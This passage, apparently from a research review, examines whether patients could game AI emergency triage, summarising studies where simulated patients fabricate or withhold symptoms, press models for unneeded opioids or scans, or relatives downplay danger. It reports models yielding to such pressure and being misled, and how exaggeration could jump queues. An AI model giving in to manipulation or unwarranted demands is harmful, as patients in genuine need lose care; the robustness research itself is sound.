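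Evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* (2026) followed 6,170 older people. Those who took more than four hours to reach a ward from the emergency department had a 44% higher risk of dying within 30 days, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and several other factors. Delayed patients tended to be more confused and to have more illnesses, so their poorer health may still explain part of the higher risk despite the adjustment.

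By contrast, *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes* (2011) found no link between the wait for a doctor and death in hospital. Such links are hard to find partly because good triage gets the sickest patients through fastest. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* (2023), patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Comparing waiting times without such adjustment can therefore make delay look harmless or even helpful.

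### How overtriage harms everyone else

Overtriage delays patients further down the queue. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, one doctor works in a busy department that uses the South African triage colours. Once an hour, a patient who should be coded green falsely reports chest pain and is coded orange. Each of these eight patients takes the doctor 15 minutes, so together they use two hours that would otherwise have gone to the patients they overtook.

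A yellow patient arrives at the start of the shift with three hours of genuine work ahead of her. If everyone is honest, she waits three hours. But the doctor now spends a quarter of every hour on false orange cases, so her wait is

3 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 4 hours

Four false cases have gone ahead of the patient and delayed her by an hour. If there were six hours of genuine cases ahead of her, she would wait the whole eight-hour shift, including the full two hours of delay from false cases. A second doctor would roughly halve the delay.

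Orange patients lose less time but can tolerate less delay. If the doctor sees patients of the same colour in order of arrival, a man with a real heart attack who arrives just after two false orange cases waits 30 minutes instead of the target ten. Red patients go straight to the resuscitation room and lose little time. Among the honest green patients, only those who arrived before the false cases are worse off, since those who arrived later would have waited behind the false cases anyway.

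The example assumes that the eight patients would have seen the doctor eventually, so their lies change only the order of the work. In practice, some would probably have gone to a clinic if they hadn't lied, and false reports of chest pain would probably lead to extra tests, so the total work would grow too.

Long stays in crowded emergency departments are associated with more deaths. Among 5.2 million patients admitted through England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018, the risk of dying within 30 days rose steadily with each hour in the department after the fifth, up to 12 hours. Data beyond that point were unreliable. There was about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a ward bed. These figures are adjusted for age, other illnesses and crowding, but not for how ill each patient was on arrival.

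Multiplying that figure by the delays in the queue example would be wrong. Hospitals keep patients in the emergency department for many hours mainly because the wards are full, and better triage doesn't create beds. Doctors call this practice boarding, and Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026) reject the argument that boarding can't be so bad if every hospital does it. False claims could add to these waits by delaying the decision to admit another patient, but no study has measured how many deaths, if any, result.

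### Statistical models on real patients

Statistical models have done well on past records. The systematic review by Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of adult emergency patients in which a model predicted critical care or serious deterioration. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random patient who deteriorated and a random patient who did not, the model would assign a higher risk to the one who deteriorated about 87% of the time.

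Results varied between studies, and a new study could plausibly find an AUC anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher. But a hospital must also decide how high a risk should trigger urgent care, and the AUC does not measure how many patients the model would miss or wrongly flag at that cutoff.

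Ashour and colleagues estimated that, depending on the assumptions, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low figures go together and the high figures do too, there would be three or four more false alarms for each extra patient found, which many hospitals would accept. These figures are calculated, not observed, and they leave out patients who game the system. If one patient in a hundred learned how to trigger an alarm, that alone could add about 100 false alarms per 10,000 visits.

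Fewer studies have followed a model into daily use. The main one, by Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, examined AI decision support for triage nurses. According to Xi's summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), nurses became better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. iatroX, a clinical AI company, reports in a blog post that across 174,648 visits at three sites, the share of critical care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and that the typical time from arrival to a treatment area fell from 12 minutes to eight.

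This is encouraging, and it is better evidence than a test on old records because nurses could ignore or misuse the software. The improvement is about 43 more patients identified for every 1,000 who needed critical care. However, staffing and patients can also change when a hospital introduces new software, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate these causes. Commercial interests also matter in this field, since Levin, who led the economic evaluation of TriageGO, and two of his co-authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

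Nurses may add little to a model's predictions. According to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, researchers at a New York hospital group asked more than 500 nurses to predict which patients would need admission, and compared their predictions with those of a model trained on over a million earlier visits. In nearly 50,000 new visits, combining the nurses' and the model's predictions was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone.

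The overall accuracy in the New York data is an average over all patients, so it gives a hospital little evidence that it can do without the nurse's opinion of the few who lie. A nurse who sees a patient walk comfortably to the desk and then describe unbearable pain has information that the model may lack. If such patients were rare in the data, the nurse's advantage with them would hardly affect the overall accuracy.

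### Language models on real patients

Language models have been less reliable. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, gave models the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into one German emergency department over about five months. They compared the models' urgency levels with the nurses'. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result came from instructions that led the model through the triage scale step by step, which seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

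Most of the models were also overconfident, and the answers varied substantially in 23% of the cases that the researchers repeated. This variation is a nuisance when a nurse is in charge, but a patient using a chatbot at home could repeat the same story until they got an answer they preferred.

Adding fixed rules to a triage tool does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two patient-facing tools, a language model with written instructions and one that added fixed triage rules, on 10,030 real emergency records from the United States. In a separate test that ran 40 cases 20 times each, the tool with rules always gave the same triage level for the same case, while the other was less consistent. But the rules made the tool less accurate. The table compares the two tools' results with the other results on real patients.

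| Who or what set the level | Compared with | Overtriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses (Sax and colleagues, 2023) | Later care | 29% | 3% |
| Patients' answers on a tablet (Trivedi and colleagues) | Nurse's level | 65% | 8% |
| Self-triage application (Önler and colleagues) | Clinician's level | 51% | 6% |
| Language model (Heerschap and colleagues) | Level in the record | 29% | 13% |
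| Language model with added rules (Heerschap and colleagues) | Level in the record | 27% | 30% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the patients and the definitions of an error differ. For instance, the nurses' overtriage rate is based on the care patients turned out to need, while the language model's is based on disagreement with the recorded level, so the two rates aren't comparable even though they look similar. The totals also don't show the most dangerous errors separately. Among patients recorded as level 1, the language model rated 67% too low, nearly always by one level. The tool with added rules rated 85% too low, and it put 45% of these patients at level 3 or below.

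Both tools worked from completed records, which is easier than questioning a patient. Srirag and colleagues tested six models, and every one agreed less well with the reference level during a conversation than on a completed record. Accuracy on records therefore may not reliably predict how a chatbot will perform when patients give facts one at a time and choose which to give first.

Symptom checkers face that situation every day, but researchers seldom learn what happened to the users. Bontrup ran 16 decision models on 10,000 real cases from a symptom-assessment service, and the best agreed with the service's existing algorithm in 56.1% of them. The same model matched the known answers in 72.1% of 233 invented cases. Agreement with another algorithm is a weak standard, since both may be wrong and both take the user's answers as true. The best model's AUC for recognising emergencies was 0.87.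 This is close to the pooled figure for hospital models, but the hospital figure instead measures how well models predicted which patients would later become critically ill.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, describes one study, by Cotte and colleagues, that examined both what users of an AI symptom checker intended to do and what care they then sought. Users became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This benefit might disappear if the answers users gave the checker also determined who got an appointment.

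### Where gaming would hide in the records

Exaggeration by patients would most obviously show up as overtriage, which is common enough to include a lot of it. If 1% of the Californian patients had been given a higher triage level because they exaggerated, they would account for about 53,000 visits, or 3.5% of the overtriage, and analysts would not notice them. Some of the 21 hospitals had two and a half times as much overtriage as others, and their patients are unlikely to differ that much in honesty.

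A patient who lies successfully can also be counted as correctly triaged. Suppose the man with back pain reports chest pain instead, and the nurse puts him at level 2. Because of the lie, he gets an electrocardiogram and blood tests. These are two types of resource, so his level counts as correct under the Californian definitions. If he had exaggerated his back pain and gone home with tablets, he would have counted as overtriaged.

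Studies that use the nurse's triage level as the right answer count that level as correct even when a patient's lie fooled the nurse. A model trained to agree with nurses could therefore learn to be fooled by the same lies.

Patients who minimise their symptoms are even harder to find in the records. Sax and colleagues excluded people who left without being seen or against medical advice, so the Californian results omit a patient who plays down chest pain and goes home before seeing a doctor, even if he dies there. If he stays and then deteriorates, he counts as undertriaged, but the results don't distinguish him from a patient whose nurse misread honest answers.

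A good score on old records is no guarantee against gaming, because patients may answer differently once they learn what the software rewards. The AUC is particularly slow to reveal this. Suppose that one in ten of the patients who are not critically ill could make themselves look exactly like those who are. This is more than most people could manage, since they would have to fake their vital signs too. Such a patient would outrank a critically ill one half the time, so the AUC would fall from 0.874 to

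0.9 × 0.874 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.837

That is still within the range that Ashour and colleagues would expect between studies. The effect on the department would be much larger. Suppose a model has the Danish triage system's sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 82%, and 1.3% of 10,000 patients are critically ill. False alarms would rise by a third, from about 1,780 to 2,380, while the model would find the same number of critically ill patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might miss the increase.

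Researchers could measure gaming without identifying individual liars. Trivedi and colleagues collected answers that did not affect anyone's place in the queue. A hospital could ask two randomly chosen groups the same questions, use the answers to help set priority in only one group, and tell patients beforehand whether their answers would count. Fear, confusion and badly worded questions should affect both groups equally, so any extra urgency reported by the group whose answers counted would be an estimate of strategic input. Abraham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with imaginary illnesses. In a real emergency department, a nurse would still need to check every patient, because the answers that counted could also place someone too low in the queue.

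## Experiments that give AI systems invented or exaggerated symptoms

Hospital records rarely distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, but researchers who invent a symptom know it is false. Several groups have tested language models this way, often with a second model playing the patient. The false information often led the models to wrong answers. However, the experiments measured diagnoses, treatment decisions or reply quality rather than urgency levels, so applying their results to triage requires some care.

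### Patients who follow a script

The most detailed experiment is *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, April 2026). It began with 107 practice cases of the kind medical schools use in exams. A language model broke each case into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report, such as when a symptom began or which medicines they take, and left out physical examination and laboratory findings. The researchers kept the 85 cases that at least one of the five tested models could diagnose by talking to a cooperative patient.

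Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient. It received the facts of the case, instructions on how to behave and a script with details to conceal or distort. Each patient had 17 versions. One was cooperative, and ten had a single difficult behaviour at one of two strengths. The five behaviours were unclear speech, mistaken beliefs about their health, inconsistent or invented statements, withholding information, and a difficult attitude. The other six versions combined two of these behaviours at full strength.

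Each of the five models questioned all 17 versions of each of the 85 patients for up to 20 turns and then gave a diagnosis, for a total of 7,225 dialogues. Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether each diagnosis was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for four of the 17 versions.

| Model | Cooperative | Fabricating | Withholding | Fabricating and withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
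| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 49.4 | 63.5 | 32.9 |
| Mean | 78.8 | 56.5 | 68.9 | 40.2 |

Fabrication cut mean accuracy by 22.4 points, compared with 9.9 for withholding, and was the only single behaviour that significantly reduced accuracy for all five models. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the exact figures are out of date. Better models may not solve the problem, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients but lost the most accuracy when patients fabricated symptoms.

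When patients contradicted themselves only occasionally, accuracy fell by 3.1 points, and vague or incoherent patients did not reduce it on average. The models therefore coped much better with a muddled true story than with a clear false one. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found similar tolerance of accidental errors. In tasks other than triage, three models read health texts containing typing mistakes, sound-alike words or missing words, and their performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 test conditions. Missing words did more harm than misspelt ones.

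The choice of cases probably makes fabrication look more effective than it would be in an emergency department. The researchers dropped cases that needed an examination or a scan, so almost the only evidence in the remaining cases was what the patient said. That is a fair approximation of triage by chatbot or telephone, but a nurse who can measure the patient's blood pressure should be harder to mislead.

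### Whether more questions help

Luo and colleagues conclude that persistent questioning can recover facts a patient withholds but cannot correct false ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 typically took 17 or 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took nine to 11. When patients were both withholding and domineering, the share of key facts obtained fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and by 16 to 18 for the other two models.

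When patients fabricated symptoms, the models still obtained most of the true facts. The share they obtained fell by only about six percentage points, but accuracy fell by 22 points because the false details led the models to the wrong conclusion. The judge estimated that false information caused a wrong diagnosis in 22% to 32% of these dialogues, regardless of how many questions the model asked. This estimate is uncertain because a second judge agreed with it only moderately.

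The accuracy figures support the conclusion less clearly. Fabricated symptoms lowered accuracy by 19 and 20 points in the two persistent models and by 22 and 31 points in the two brief ones, so longer questioning may have helped a little. Five models are too few to tell, and they differ in much more than how many questions they ask. A better test would compare the same model when it asks fewer questions and when it asks more.

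A routine question can keep a model from being misled by invented symptoms. One patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. In a version that combined fabrication with denial, the patient invented a pounding headache and a sore neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 had no particular reason to doubt the story, but it asked about medicines, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right.

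### Two behaviours at once

Fabrication did more damage in combination with another behaviour than its separate effect would predict. Withholding is a good example. With a fabricating patient, the models kept 72% of their original accuracy (56.5 ÷ 78.8), and with a withholding patient they kept 87% (68.9 ÷ 78.8). If the two effects were independent, a patient who did both would leave them with

78.8 × 0.72 × 0.87 ≈ 49%

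The observed accuracy was 40.2%, about nine points lower than the calculation predicts. When patients combined withholding with denial, the models' accuracy was 60.0%, almost exactly what the same calculation predicts.

A plausible explanation is that when a patient invents a symptom but answers everything else honestly, the honest answers may contradict the invented symptom. If the patient also conceals the inconvenient facts, nothing is left to contradict it. This matters for triage because people who lie about one symptom have good reason to leave out whatever would reveal the lie. For example, a man who falsely claims chest pain will probably not mention that he hurt his back lifting a sofa.

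Some of the extra failures must be due to chance, since a model can answer differently when tested on the same patient again. The researchers looked at cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with the cooperative patient and with each behaviour alone. Models misdiagnosed 35% to 44% of these cases when the patient combined fabrication with another behaviour, compared with 11% to 16% for pairs without fabrication. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

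### When a wrong diagnosis is the right triage decision

Luo and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a 59-year-old man who has benign positional vertigo, a harmless condition in which moving the head sets off brief spells of spinning. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only fabricated information and when he only withheld information. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke.

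According to the paper's main account, the man concealed how short the spells were and what triggered them, and added slurred speech and blurred vision. The benchmark counts the four diagnoses as failures. But anyone told that a dizzy 59-year-old man has been slurring his words should suspect a stroke and get him assessed urgently. A high urgency level would be overtriage for his true condition but correct for the symptoms he described. The benchmark would give a point to a model that ignored this red flag and confidently told him he had harmless vertigo.

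The paper is inconsistent about whether he invented slurred speech. The script in its appendix doesn't include it. Instead, the man changes his answers about whether he vomited, whether the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes or about three, and whether he still feels unwell. None of the five models ultimately warned of a stroke. That is alarming if he reported slurred speech, but if he only changed his answers, it is reassuring that fabrication alone misled none of them.

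The one model that got the combined version right, Qwen 3.5 Plus, asked whether the attack began when the patient changed the position of his head, for example by rolling over in bed. It then carried out a head-position test in text, which brought on the vertigo. A real test would be valuable evidence, but this result came from the language model that was playing the patient.

The same problem arises in the case of the patient with the invented sore neck. Four models made a serious diagnostic error, but it would probably not have changed the patient's place in the queue, because meningitis and neuroleptic malignant syndrome are both emergencies. The 22.4-point fall in accuracy therefore can't be converted into a rate of overtriage or undertriage.

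### Measuring robustness in triage

A test for triage should record the urgency level the system assigns and use matched cases, because results from only false or only genuine symptoms would be misleading. Researchers could take a minor case, add a false symptom, and count how often the system raises the level. They would also need to check that the system still treats genuine emergencies as urgent when patients report that symptom in the same words.

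In a hypothetical example, 100 patients with minor complaints falsely report chest pain, and 100 patients with heart attacks describe their pain in the same words. For each of three systems, the table shows how many patients in each group it rates as urgent.

| System | False chest pain, at first | Heart attacks, at first | False chest pain, after checks | Heart attacks, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
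| Believes everyone | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Doubts everyone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Believes, then checks | 95 | 95 | 50 | 93 |

A test that covered only the liars and only the first decision would make the system that discounts everyone's reported symptoms look the most robust, although it misses 60 heart attacks. A system that receives only words can't treat two people differently when they say the same thing, so it can improve only by getting more information, such as an electrocardiogram, a medical record or the answer to a better question. The third system does this, but it requires 190 rounds of checks and misses two additional heart attacks, so a fair evaluation would report those too.

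Researchers must also decide what counts as the correct triage level. Heerschap and colleagues chose not to judge triage mainly by later outcomes, because a patient with potentially life-threatening symptoms may rightly get a high level and then recover without intensive care. The same reasoning applies to a patient who lies. Researchers should judge the first level against the information available to the system at that point, and the level assigned after checks against the patient's true condition.

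Experiments with invented or exaggerated symptoms could adapt an existing test from research on bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes a test that attaches positive or negative wording to the same detail in a patient's description and records how the model's Emergency Severity Index level shifts. To test fabrication, researchers could replace those details with false symptoms. To test exaggeration, they could raise the stated severity in steps, from mild pain to the worst ever, to see how far a patient would have to exaggerate before the model assigns a more urgent level.

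### Patients who are confused or mistaken

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, March 2026) tested how models respond to difficult statements that patients made without meaning to deceive. Its benchmark, CPB-Bench, contains 692 English and Chinese dialogues from real or role-played consultations in which patients contradict themselves, state something medically false, propose their own diagnosis or resist the doctor's advice. The researchers cut off each dialogue after the difficult statement and had a model write the doctor's next reply. A reply failed if, for instance, it used contradictory information without clarifying which part was true.

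Failures were uncommon in the better models. GPT-5 failed three times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 14 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 19 times and the older GPT-4 failed 30 times. The small Llama 3.1 8B failed 95 times. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and human checks found its labels about 78% accurate. Contradictions caused problems across the models. The researchers also continued 189 of the failed conversations with a simulated patient, and the models rarely corrected themselves.

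Another test used real consultations about young children, edited so that the parent gave two incompatible answers. In one set, the parent first denied that the child had a symptom and then reported it. Across ten models, human reviewers confirmed 247 failures in this set, and in 175 of them the model accepted that the symptom was present. This is the safer mistake in triage, but it would also help someone who notices that an honest answer is leading to a low urgency level and changes it partway through.

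A measurement helps triage only if the AI system gives it more weight than the patient's comments about it. In one of the original dialogues, a patient says his diabetes is under control but gives his blood sugar as 800 mg/dL, several times the normal level. Li and colleagues inserted 50 abnormal values into other dialogues, most of them risky or life-threatening and five impossible. Llama 3.3 70B failed to question or address 35 of them and GPT-4 failed on 31, often by telling the patient that the value was fine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two.

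Telling the models to be more careful also led to unnecessary corrections. An instruction describing the failures to avoid reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures from 19 to three, but its unnecessary corrections rose from two to 25 in 352 ordinary dialogues, where patients had said nothing that needed correcting. Its failure rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, while its rate of unnecessary corrections in the ordinary dialogues rose by 6.5 points. In a service where most patients are clear and honest, such an instruction would bother many more people than it helped, though one missed danger may matter more than several unnecessary corrections. Asking models to reason step by step increased failures for some of them, including GPT-4o mini, whose failures rose from 16 to 40.

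### Patients who keep asking

Some patients keep pressing for treatment after a refusal, without inventing symptoms. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2025 on three requests for care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for probably viral sinusitis, and opioids for a recent back strain. The models played the doctor and had the relevant guidelines in their instructions.

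Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and was instructed never to accept a refusal. In each ten-exchange conversation, it used one of five tactics: fear, stories about other people's treatment, direct challenges, treating the request as already settled, or citing supposed research. With five runs of each combination, each model playing the doctor faced 75 patients, for a total of 1,425 encounters. A panel of three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the doctor gave in. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and agreed with the panel almost perfectly.

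Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in to patients' requests, while GPT-5 did in 17% of encounters, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47% and Mistral Medium 3.1 in all of them. Newer models did not always give in less often. GPT-5 mini did so five times as often as the older GPT-4.1 nano. Success rates varied little by tactic, from 35% to 39%, but more by request. Patients got the scan in 44% of encounters, antibiotics in 38% and opioids in 27%. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan about half the time patients requested it.

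Insisting on a scan resembles insisting on an urgent appointment, so a model that yields to one might well yield to the other. It is less certain that a model that resists one would resist the other. These patients had no red flags, and the guidelines told the models to refuse. A patient who falsely claimed that the headache was sudden and the worst of their life would give the doctor a legitimate reason to order the scan, so a perfect score in this experiment is not evidence that a model can resist fabricated symptoms. All three requests were also for unneeded care, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, even though it would be dangerous in an emergency department.

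### Invented details in clinical text

False information can also reach a model through a written case rather than a conversation. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put fabricated details into clinical vignettes and counted how often models elaborated on them. The rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A cautionary instruction cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give less random answers did not significantly lower the rates.

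GPT-4o is now an old model, and elaborating on a false detail is not the same as assigning the wrong urgency level. This kind of test is also limited in what it can show about patients, because a model with enough medical knowledge can reject a disease or laboratory test that does not exist, but medical knowledge alone cannot show that a particular patient does not have chest pain.

The way a false claim is presented may matter as much as its content. HIT Consultant (2026), a health-technology news site, reported that, in a later study with the same first author, models tended to trust false claims that appeared in realistic clinical notes. If so, an intermediary who writes like a doctor would deceive a model more easily than a patient typing in a chat window would. The nurses in the Western Cape who accepted general practitioners' letters about old back injuries were making a similar mistake.

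*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* examines a separate security problem, in which text that reaches a model contains hidden instructions meant to change its behaviour.

### How realistic the tests are

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested medical language models with misleading, hostile or altered inputs. Two physicians judged whether each study imitated something that could plausibly happen in practice. They judged that 11 did, three partly did and 19 did not. The search ended in September 2025, before MedDialBench, CPB-Bench and SycoEval-EM were published.

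The reviewers asked what a practising clinician might plausibly type, and they treated deceptive intent as something "that would not arise in real clinical interactions". They gave 15 of their 19 negative verdicts for that reason, including the one on Omar and colleagues' experiment. The rule makes sense for a tool that only clinicians use, since they rarely set out to fool their own software, but not for one that patients use, since some patients have a reason to deceive it. The verdicts therefore don't show that most robustness research is irrelevant to real patients.

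The rule does exclude some tests that have little to do with triage, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong examination answer is right. Whatever the patient's intent, Chang and colleagues also criticize nearly all the studies for testing a model's response to a single prompt, whereas doctors revise their opinion as they learn more. MedDialBench and SycoEval-EM improve on this by using whole conversations, but in both a language model plays the patient.

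### What simulated patients leave out

*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* points out that most simulated patients are cooperative and truthful. One that lies is therefore an advance, though it may still be a poor imitation of a person who lies. Luo and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 to play the patient because, in a pilot test, it carried out all nine of the scripted behaviours they checked for, while the other candidates carried out between two and six. This makes the experiment cleaner, because a patient that fails to lie can't test how the doctor handles lies. It also means that the models faced something closer to the trained actors whom real doctors almost never detect than to a patient improvising in a waiting room.

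The script gave the patient another advantage because the language model that wrote it knew the true diagnosis and all the facts, so it could choose false details that pointed to a particular wrong answer. Few patients know enough medicine to do that, although a chatbot could help them.

The experiment may have made lying less effective than it could be, because the patient gave only the main complaint in the first turn and the difficult behaviour emerged gradually. Someone lying to be seen sooner would presumably mention chest pain at once. Srirag and colleagues found that later evidence did little to change the triage level models chose after hearing the opening complaint, so a lie told at the start might do more damage than one told later.

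Language models also exaggerate differently from people. *The Average Patient* reports that students whom researchers had told to feign an injury for a tuition discount did not score higher overall than genuinely injured students. Of 17 language models given the same instruction, 15 scored higher overall and answered "extremely" more often than when they portrayed an injured student.

Real patients are often unsure, but the simulated patient that Heerschap and colleagues used could not say "not sure" and answered "no" to any symptom missing from the record. In their repeated runs, 78% of its answers to the fixed-rule tool were negative. Nobody could tell how many of those symptoms the original patients had denied and how many had gone unrecorded. When a real patient hesitates over a question, a nurse has a reason to ask it again, though the patient may also be deciding which answer will help.

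The simulated patients in these experiments have no motives of their own. The patient in SycoEval-EM keeps demanding a scan because its instructions forbid it to accept a refusal, whereas a real patient might give up after being reassured, getting bored or worrying about looking foolish. The patient in MedDialBench has no reason to prefer one wrong diagnosis to another. Someone gaming triage has a specific aim and may stop pretending after achieving it, as the patients in Cape Town did when they got out of their wheelchairs.

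## Experiments that play down danger or discredit the patient

False or misleading information can also push a seriously ill patient down the queue. A relative may insist that the pain is nothing serious, or a note in the record may make the patient look unreliable. Researchers have tested language models with both kinds of information. Unlike the experiments with invented symptoms, most of these measured urgency or priority. The average effects were mostly modest, but they were large in some models and cases.

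### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature that gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.

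In each vignette, they then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it included a comment from family or friends making light of the symptoms. Each of these four factors had two options, which gave 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses in total, each from a new conversation.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had independently set the correct levels using published guidelines. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct level.

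| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the last row made headlines. It represents 33 of 64 responses to just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in five of 32. Since the 32 asthma responses all concern the same patient, they are closer to one test repeated with small changes than to 32 separate tests. A reviewer for the journal made the same objection to the whole design, noting that most of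 the variations hardly affected the answers.

The same reviewer had earlier questioned the small number of emergencies, so the researchers tested four textbook cases on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six emergencies, it undertriaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported undertriage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, which is true only if the textbook cases are excluded. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include.

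The asthma case is still worrying. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low blood oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which the researchers took as a warning of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanations repeatedly cited the vignette's reassuring detail that the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient who wanted to stay at home might therefore get a lower urgency level without lying, by listing everything that was still normal.

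### A relative who makes light of it

Psychologists call the influence of an early suggestion on a later judgement "anchoring", and Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the term to the comments from family and friends. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice for the plain version of the same vignette in 32 of 240 responses with the comment (13.3%) and in eight of 240 without it (3.3%).

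They reported this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is

(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case. Suppose a comment raises the chance of a change from 10% to 50% in one case and from 1% to about 8% in another. The odds ratio is 9 in each case but only about 7 when the two are pooled. Pooling lowers the ratio when responses change much more easily in some cases than in others. Both calculations are legitimate, but a change was four times as likely, not 11.7 times, and the increase was ten percentage points.

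The interval is wide because only 40 responses changed. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three times the published one. Even the lowest plausible value is well above 1, and the result remained significant after a correction for testing eight hypotheses, so the comments very probably had some effect, though its size is much less certain.

The direction of the effect is less clear than the press coverage might suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and so 19 were towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 changes occurred without a comment, and depending on their direction, between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes with a comment lowered the urgency, or 5% to 9% of the borderline responses with a comment. One reviewer described the comments as "false reassurance/alarm", which would explain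 some of the increases, but the researchers describe them as minimising. On these figures, a minimising comment made the advice less stable but did not consistently lower its urgency.

Changes in borderline cases were also rarely dangerous by the physicians' standard. The physicians had accepted two levels for these cases, and only three of the 480 responses fell below the lower one. Most of the borderline scenarios, including appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg, lay between levels C and D, so a typical reduction meant seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

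In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the comments did not increase undertriage, which occurred in 15 of 112 responses with a comment and 20 of 112 without. That difference could easily be chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that someone's opinion has less influence when the clinical signs are strong. That is plausible, but these cases came from only seven scenarios.

The comments were also a mild form of minimising, because the message still described every symptom. If a relative rings on the patient's behalf and leaves out the chest pain, the model lacks that evidence entirely. MedDialBench tested simulated patients who withheld facts and showed that this can mislead a model even when nobody offers an opinion.

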